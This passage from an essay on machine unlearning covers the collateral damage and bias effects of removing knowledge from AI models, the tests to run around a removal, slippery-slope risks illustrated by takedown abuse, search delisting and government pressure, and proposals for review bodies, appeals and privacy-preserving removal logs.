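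*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in programs that sort photographs of faces into young and old men and women. When the category "young woman" was removed, accuracy for older women, the smallest group, rose by 61 to 71 percentage points, apparently because the programs had started to label women of any age as old. With another removal method, accuracy fell by 28 to 41 points for men of both ages but did not fall for older women.

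These methods changed how the program compares pictures with labels, without retraining it, and erasing a whole category is different from deleting one person's photographs. Still, the experiment suggests that the smallest group does not always lose most. The harm depended on the method and on which groups the program treated as similar, so an owner has to test each group separately.

### Ways to reduce the damage

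Defenders of removal can reply that most of this damage comes from altering a finished model, and that owners can avoid it by planning ahead. When O'Brien and colleagues included a classifier in their filter for hazardous biology, the filter hardly changed the model's general knowledge. Roland and colleagues confined virology to a module that the owner can switch off with little loss in other subjects. Neither method requires reversing what the model has learned.

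Splitting a model into separately trained parts is a good option for the next model, but it doesn't help with the current one. Qiu and colleagues also mention research on fairness problems in such models, so this approach needs testing too.

The owner of a finished model can try to confine each change to parameters that matter little for anything else. Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method steers each removal request toward different parameters and makes smaller changes to those that earlier requests used. After five requests, utility was 0.45, compared with 0.18 for the standard method. When the researchers switched off only the parameter selection, utility fell to 0.39, so selection accounts for some of the benefit but not all.

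*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) instead separates the model's internal representation of the target from the rest. Over four requests to remove news articles, a standard method lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was meant to keep, while the new method lost 3.0%. However, the new method's forgetting score dropped from 0.84 to 0.60, while the standard method's rose to 1.00. The two methods' combined scores for forgetting and retention ended up close, so the new method had mostly exchanged damage to other knowledge for weaker forgetting.

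Other methods directly protect retained examples that resemble the removed ones. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Kumaran, Unni and colleagues, 2026) takes the retained data into account when choosing which parameters to change, which reduced the damage to similar pictures in all eleven settings tested on a small image model. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes giving similar retained examples more weight during removal. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) restricts each update to reduce interference with earlier removals, and reports that this preserves more utility without weakening forgetting.

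Owners therefore have fewer excuses for using crude methods, but none of these results justifies skipping the tests.

### What to test before and after a removal

In their survey, Xu and colleagues propose a rule for calling a removal successful. What remains of the target must not exceed one limit, the model's general ability must meet a second, and changes to other material must stay below a third. The owner has to declare all three limits before seeing the results. An owner that skips a required test has no basis for claiming success.

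The owner should run every test on the model before the removal, to have a baseline for measuring losses. It can also estimate the damage in advance. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical programs to predict it from features such as how far the forget set is from the material at risk. For subjects the programs had not seen, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings ranged from about 0.5 to 0.93, depending on the model and method (1 would be perfect). Such predictions are good enough for choosing between two versions of a forget set, but too unreliable to replace testing after the removal.

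| What to test | How | Result that should stop the removal |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Reworded questions and attempts at extraction | The model produces it more often than the agreed limit |
| Neighboring material | New questions from outside the retain set, with and without a mention of the removed subject | The collateral ratio or the loss itself exceeds its limit |
| General ability | Broad tests of knowledge, math and writing | The total loss since the original model exceeds its limit |
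| Refusals | Harmful prompts in every area, and harmless ones | The model refuses clearly fewer harmful prompts in an area outside the request |
| Earlier removals | The tests from previous requests | An earlier target returns |
| Groups of people | Separate scores for each group and for rare names and details | One group loses clearly more accuracy or privacy than the others |

After each round of removal, the owner should compare the model's general ability with the original model's, because comparing it only with the previous version hides a slow decline. If each of 50 rounds reduces the remaining ability by 1%, every round looks harmless, but the model ends up with about 61% of its original ability (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61).

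The tests also need enough questions. A score of 60% on a 200-question test has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points (at the usual 95% confidence level), so the test could easily miss a loss as large as the one Su and colleagues found in neighboring passages. With 2,000 questions, the margin is about 2 points.

If a result crosses a limit, the owner should keep the previous version in service, with a filter for the target, and try a narrower forget set or a gentler method. If that also fails, the owner should leave the target out of the next model. For an unpublished open-weight model, the owner can also delay publication, which makes users wait but avoids having to release a model that is either dangerous or damaged.

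## How grounds for removal spread, and who should decide

Suppose a model's owner removes a dangerous laboratory protocol from it, and tests show that the rest of the model still works. A year later, a health ministry asks the owner to remove reports about a failed vaccine program. The ministry argues that those reports could also lead to deaths, and that the owner has already accepted saving lives as a good enough reason for removal. Someone who foresaw this request might have opposed the first removal, even if they didn't object to removing the protocol itself.

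The worry is that once owners remove things from a model for good reasons, people with weaker reasons will find it easier to get removals too. This is a prediction about how other people will behave, so evidence can support or contradict it.

### How a first removal could lead to worse ones

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) uses "slippery slope" for any situation in which a decision you like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. Even if you can draw a sensible line between the two decisions, the people who decide later may not draw it in the same place.

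One way a first step can lead to a second is by making it cheaper. Volokh imagines a city considering street cameras, where 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. In each of the last two groups, 30% think the cameras cost too much.

| What voters want | Support before the city buys cameras | Support once the cameras are up |
|---|---|---|
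| No cameras | 20% | 20% |
| Cameras without face recognition | 14% | 20% |
| Cameras with face recognition | 42% | 60% |

At first, a proposal for cameras with face recognition would lose with 42% of the vote. Plain cameras win with 56%, because people who want face recognition and people who want only plain cameras both vote for them. After the city has paid for the cameras, 60% support adding face recognition, so the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

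For a model's owner, the equivalent of the cameras is the staff and software for finding documents, changing the model and testing it. How much these help with the next removal depends on the method. Unlearning the ministry's reports would probably still damage what the model knows about vaccines, even with good tools. But an owner with a working filter can add a new topic in an afternoon. The danger from removal becoming easier is therefore greatest with suppression, which is also the method owners use most.

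Volokh describes a related mechanism in which people who doubted a ban want it strictly enforced once it exists, because they dislike seeing anyone flout a rule. Similarly, if a narrow removal fails because users can reconstruct the protocol from general virology, the failure could lead someone to propose removing virology too.

A first step can also change attitudes. People without firm views often assume that an existing practice is right, and Volokh expects this especially with complicated subjects that seem to call for experts. Machine unlearning is such a subject. People also simplify what they remember. Copyright protects expression but not facts, and trademark law restricts confusing advertisements but not newspaper articles, but Volokh finds that some courts and legislators have concluded from such laws that lawmakers may create whatever intellectual property rights they want. Similarly,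 if an owner removes a phone number, a song lyric and a protocol for three different reasons, each with its own limit, the public may remember only that owners remove things that hurt somebody.

The last mechanism is precedent. A court or review team that tries to treat similar cases alike may extend an earlier decision because its limit seems arbitrary, even if the people who made that decision wrote the limit down.

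The worry is justified only if at least one of these mechanisms is at work and removes an obstacle that was holding the weaker requesters back. If a government can already order whatever it likes, an owner's decision about a protocol hardly matters.

### Misuse, overuse and underuse

Floridi divides the ethical risks of unlearning into misuse, overuse and underuse. Misuse includes political censorship and less obvious cases, such as a company wanting an embarrassing fact left out for public relations. Overuse may occur if unlearning becomes cheap and owners train on whatever they can find, planning to remove the problems later. Floridi thinks search engines already work this way, collecting first and blocking when someone complains. Hine, Novelli and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Trustworthy AI Through Machine Unlearning*, likewise warn companies against using unlearning to escape responsibility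 for data they should never have used, such as the abuse images in LAION-5B.

Underuse means owners block material when the complaint calls for real removal. Because blocking costs less, Floridi expects it to remain the main competitor of unlearning unless the law requires more.

Overuse of removal can contribute to misuse, which is what people usually have in mind when they talk about a slippery slope. An owner that trained a model carelessly will receive more valid requests and have less time to examine each request, so bad ones are more likely to be granted.

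### False copyright notices

Copyright has the longest record of removal on request. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website or search engine avoids liability for other people's infringement if it promptly takes down material after receiving a notice. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield drew a random sample from more than 108 million requests made over six months, mostly to Google's web search, and law students checked the sample by hand.

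Nearly 30% of the requests were questionable. One in 25 targeted a page that didn't match the work it supposedly copied, which suggests about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set. About one in 14 raised a question of fair use.

In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70% raised serious questions about their validity. One person had sent 53% of the sample, all of it probably invalid, which almost doubled the rate. Among the other requests, the rate was about 36%, since (70 − 53) / 47 ≈ 0.36.

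Many of these questionable requests look like errors by automated systems rather than dishonest claims. Google helped fund the study and has an interest in showing that notices are unreliable, although the researchers state that it had no say in the methods or results.

Other evidence points to deliberate abuse. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) describes nearly 34,000 notices that researcher Shreya Tewari found in Lumen, a public archive of removal requests. The senders appear to have copied articles, backdated the copies, and then claimed that the originals infringed copyright. Berkman Klein Center's *More Local News Caught in Flood of Unrelated Copyright Takedown Requests* (2024) reports that many wrongful notices listed local news articles unrelated to the complaint, probably because an automated system had added them.

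In June 2026, someone using the name DRF Corporation got Google to remove a critical Press Gazette story about a casino marketing company from its search results. They claimed that the story had copied a Reddit post, but the post was about a different subject. Google never told Press Gazette about the removal, and restored the story after a few days. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that the same name appears on more than 10,000 requests. In Nicaragua, news outlets received copyright claims for publishing the president's speeches.

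The law does little to discourage this. A person who contests a notice must do so under penalty of perjury, while the sender mainly needs a good-faith belief in the claim. EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) reports that a federal court in Massachusetts accepted even an unreasonable belief. EFF represents the journalists and plans to appeal.

In these cases, the senders falsely claimed a ground for removal that Google already accepted, copyright infringement. Google was never persuaded that protecting a casino marketer from criticism is a good reason to remove an article, so the accepted grounds didn't spread. The procedure was designed to be quick for honest rights-holders, and it was just as quick for these senders. This supports the worry about removal becoming easier, but the sensible response is to check the facts of each claim, since refusing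 all copyright requests would punish honest rights-holders too.

### A decade of search delistings

Search delistings are a better test of whether a ground for removal expands, because Google has to weigh privacy against the public interest in each case. Google began accepting requests in May 2014, after the *Google Spain* judgment. Its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* counts 1,728,375 requests by February 16, 2025, covering 6.8 million links. Google had refused to delist 48.7% of the links it had decided on. Since 2016, private individuals have made about 91% of the requests, and politicians and government officials less than 2%.

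The decisions vary with the type of page. According to *Five years of the right to be forgotten*, a study by Google employees, Google delisted 53% of links to directories and social media, 35% of links to news and 19% of links to government pages. It refused to delist 11 articles and blog posts about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice, but delisted 12 pages about an Austrian student whose fraternity invitation had quoted banned nationalist lyrics, in a case that prosecutors later dropped. Google chose these examples, so they may show its best decisions.

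The acceptance rate has risen, however. SiliconANGLE's *Why Google rejects half of all ‘right to be forgotten’ requests* (2018) put it at about 43%, compared with 51.3% in 2025. For the overall rate to rise that far, Google must have accepted roughly 57% of the links it decided on in between. These figures don't show whether reviewers gradually became more generous, as the account of changing attitudes would predict, or requesters learned which requests succeed.

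More people with something to hide may also be requesting delisting. Polskie Radio reports that Polish requests rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, with growing use by companies, public institutions and politicians, though private individuals still made over 90% of them. The trend is worth watching, but after more than ten years the right to delisting has not become a way for politicians to erase their records.

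### When a government wants different answers

The Chinese state can restrict model output without relying on a precedent. Since August 2023, its rules for public generative AI services have required output to reflect "core socialist values" and banned content that incites people to overthrow the state. A technical standard adds a test in which a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

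The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared how Chinese and American models answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused much more often and gave shorter answers. Part of the difference may come from training on censored web text, which would influence a model even if its owner never filtered its replies.

This censorship does not depend on a model's owner having first removed someone's phone number. Chinese authorities controlled newspapers and search engines long before anyone could remove knowledge from a trained model, and they applied the same policy to AI models. Refusing Keller's request in Europe would not give any user in China a better answer about Tiananmen Square.

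The United States is harder to classify. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies to language models that federal agencies buy. The order described diversity, equity and inclusion as a harmful ideology and included a complaint about a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its developer may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Agencies must request a description of the model, its usage policy and guidance for users. Sellers must offer a way to report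 answers that break the rules. An agency can also ask about the model's hidden instructions, tests with paired political prompts, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It can end the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The following May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter that covers these rules for its own purchases.

The memo does not require anyone to remove an idea from a model or regulate what private customers use. Like any customer, an agency may prefer a model that doesn't lecture its staff. But the government is a very large customer, and a company that sells everyone the same model may change it for everyone to keep the contract. The memo's demand for neutrality is also hard to reconcile with an order that singles out one side's ideas.

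The order does show a ground for removal expanding. Inaccurate pictures of historical figures are a fair complaint, but the order used them to support a much vaguer complaint about ideology. This resembles the pattern Volokh describes, in which people draw a broad lesson from a narrow case. Still, there is no sign that earlier removals made the order possible. A president who wanted to change what agencies buy could have done so even if no owner had ever removed anything from a model.

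### Refusals have victims too

Studies of removal mostly count what platforms take down by mistake. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), which keeps a list of such studies, says it hopes for more data on people harmed by unlawful material that stayed online. Without that data, the record above is incomplete. If model owners refused every request for fear of what might be requested next, strangers would keep calling Keller, and users could keep making fake nude images of their classmates.

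Volokh calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency," in which people reject a measure that most of them think is good because they fear what it might lead to. A firm limit on the later step can solve this. For example, gun owners have less reason to oppose registering their guns if a constitutional right rules out confiscation. Similarly, a model's owner could commit never to remove a whole field of science or accurate information about how officials do their jobs. A journalist who worries about censorship could then support Keller's request more comfortably.

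Such limits don't always last. Volokh concedes that the US Constitution probably slowed the growth of federal power but didn't stop it. An owner can also make the later step harder. Volokh's city could buy cameras that don't work with face recognition, and an owner could build a removal system that accepts particular documents and strings of text but not topics or opinions. Someone could still decide to rebuild the system, but other people would probably notice that decision.

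### Who should decide

The model's owner can act fastest and is the only one who can search the training data without permission, but it also has reasons to approve removal requests too easily. Copyright law rewards a company for removing material and rarely punishes it for removing too much. Waugh reports an estimate that about 100 reviewers at Google deal with more than a million copyright requests a day. If they read every request, each reviewer would have less than three seconds per request in an eight-hour day. Google replies that most of its copyright removals come from senders with a record of valid requests.

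Owners have some commercial reason to resist removal requests. *Right to be Delisted (2025)*, a survey experiment, found that people generally felt warmer toward a search engine that left information of public interest accessible than toward one that delisted it. That pressure applies only if users know about the decision.

A regulator can demand internal records and compare owners with one another. Appealing to one is a good option for someone like Keller, who can't afford a lawsuit. But regulators are poorly suited to deciding whether a model may criticize the government, because ministers often choose their leaders or set their budgets. Hine and colleagues advise against laws that prescribe unlearning as a technique, since such laws soon become outdated. The regulator should say what result the requester is entitled to and let the owner choose the method.

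Courts hear both sides and are usually more independent, but they are slow, and the cost can deter people with good complaints, as it did the Australian mayor Brian Hood. An owner also has to check that a court order is real before acting on it.

An independent panel could handle disputes that matter to many people but don't fit existing law, such as how a model should describe a contested war. Meta has had such a panel, the Oversight Board, for its social networks since 2020. A panel can take only a few cases, and it may become timid if the model's owner pays its members and can replace them. It should have its own long-term funding and publish its reasons.

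Each kind of request should go to the people least likely to be biased about it. The model's owner can decide ordinary requests about private details and copied works, with an appeal to a regulator or court. Experts under a duty of confidentiality should review requests about hazardous knowledge, because the owner may be too anxious about its reputation or too eager to keep its model useful. A government that wants a political answer changed should have to convince a court, and the owner should not make the change voluntarily before the court rules. Court review will not help in a country where the courts do what the government wants. An owner there has to decide whether to comply, challenge the order or leave.

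### Why a missing answer is hard to notice

When a website deletes an article, the link stops working, the author can complain, and someone may have saved a copy. Press Gazette learned about its missing story from professionals who track search rankings. Removing a fact from a model leaves no broken link, and the model can still answer a question fluently without that fact, so the user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

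Even a user who suspects a removal has trouble proving it. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may give a different answer to the same question tomorrow. The owner may also have withdrawn the earlier version needed for comparison. When owners replace models every few months, an omission looks much like the ordinary differences between two versions.

This matters for how grounds for removal spread, as well as for the user. Volokh warns that people may judge a first step too favorably when its benefits are easy to see and the people it harms don't know they are being harmed. Keller notices when the calls stop, but a student who never hears about a removed scandal will not complain, so every removal can look like a success.

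An owner should therefore keep a sealed copy of the model from before each round of removals, along with test questions that would reveal what changed. Auditors could then compare the versions. For illegal images or stolen personal records, keeping the old model would defeat the purpose of removal, so the owner should keep only the test results. Hine and colleagues also recommend recording each version of the training data in storage that attackers can't reach.

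### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

The Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics wrote for social networks in 2018, recommend that companies publish the number of removals, notify the people whose posts they remove, and offer a timely appeal. Model owners can use all three practices but have to modify them, because there is often no single affected author to notify when something is removed from a model.

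First, a model's owner should publish the grounds it accepts for removal, with examples of requests it would refuse. This helps honest requesters and makes it easier to notice if the owner quietly expands those grounds. Hine and colleagues want request forms that people without technical knowledge can find and use. They also recommend that owners assess the likely effects on accuracy and bias before removing anything, because malicious requesters could otherwise use deletion requests to leave a minority group underrepresented in the data.

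Notice should go to whoever can best contest the request. If someone asks a model's owner to leave a news article out of the next model, the owner should tell the newspaper. If the request is to block certain answers, the owner can tell users. Floridi imagines a chatbot explaining that it can't discuss someone's old bankruptcy because of a court decision. That kind of explanation would work for a public dispute, but here it would reveal the bankruptcy to anyone who asked about the man. The chatbot could avoid this by showing the same general message for every private individual, stating that it withholds some personal information.

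Keller should be able to appeal a refusal, and a newspaper, a researcher or an ordinary user should be able to appeal a removal that affects the public. Until a dispute is settled, the owner should avoid whichever mistake would be worse. It should block an intimate image at once, because even a few hours online can do lasting harm, but leave a news story in place until someone has checked the complaint. Under US copyright law, by contrast, a platform that receives a challenge to a removal waits 10 to 14 business days before restoring the material, and by then a news story may no longer be current.

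The owner should also ask for evidence, limit how many requests an unknown sender can file, and stop accepting requests from people who lie. These checks would have stopped DRF Corporation long before its ten-thousandth notice, and would take Keller only a few minutes.

Finally, many removals should have an expiry date. The memo on federal purchasing lapses after two years unless the government extends it. An owner could apply the same rule to blocks on disputed public claims, so that someone has to review the evidence to renew them. Removals of phone numbers need less frequent review, though a phone company may eventually reassign a number. Removals of illegal images should never expire. An owner can easily end a removal by switching off a filter or by changing the list of documents to leave out of the next model. Unlearned knowledge does not come back when the removal expires, which is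 another reason to use reversible measures when the facts are in dispute.

### A log that does not advertise what it hides

A public log of removals could show whether an owner's grounds are expanding, but a careless one would lead readers to Keller's number or show a terrorist which protocol matters. Lumen has dealt with a version of this problem for more than two decades. It removes the names of people who say they have been defamed, even when the name appears inside a web address. For sites that often host intimate images, it may show the full addresses only to affiliated researchers. But for copyright notices, it usually keeps both the rights-holder's name and the address of the page, because nobody could detect abuse without them.

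A log for models can follow the same principle and hide private people and dangerous details while naming institutions.

| Request | What everyone can read | What only auditors can read |
|---|---|---|
| Keller's phone number | A private person asked; the owner filtered a contact detail and excluded it from the next model | Her name, the number and the three web pages |
| A mayor's expenses | The mayor's name and office; the owner refused because the record concerns public conduct | Any private details in the request |
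| A laboratory protocol | The owner removed hazardous biological information; the loss in neighboring subjects | The documents, the test questions and the experts' names |
| A ministry's reports | The ministry's name, its legal argument and the decision | Personal details of patients |

Each entry should include the outcome. Search Engine Journal explains that a notice in Lumen doesn't prove that the claim was valid or that the platform acted on it. With outcomes, readers could calculate refusal rates for each ground and type of requester. If an owner refused 90% of politicians' requests one year and 40% the next, readers could ask the owner to explain the change.

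Even a vague entry can reveal something if it appears the day after a particular request. The owner can reduce this risk by publishing entries in batches every few months and combining rare categories. But the owner should report government requests sooner, since the public may want to object before an election.

Auditors also need to know that the owner hasn't rewritten the confidential part. The owner can add a long random string to each full entry, calculate a hash of the result, and publish the hash. Without the string, an outsider can't use the hash to work out Keller's number, even by guessing. In a dispute, the owner gives the auditor the entry and the string, and the auditor recalculates the hash, which would be different if the entry had changed. This doesn't prove that the owner logged every removal, so auditors should also compare the log with the owner's filters, training records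 and sealed models.
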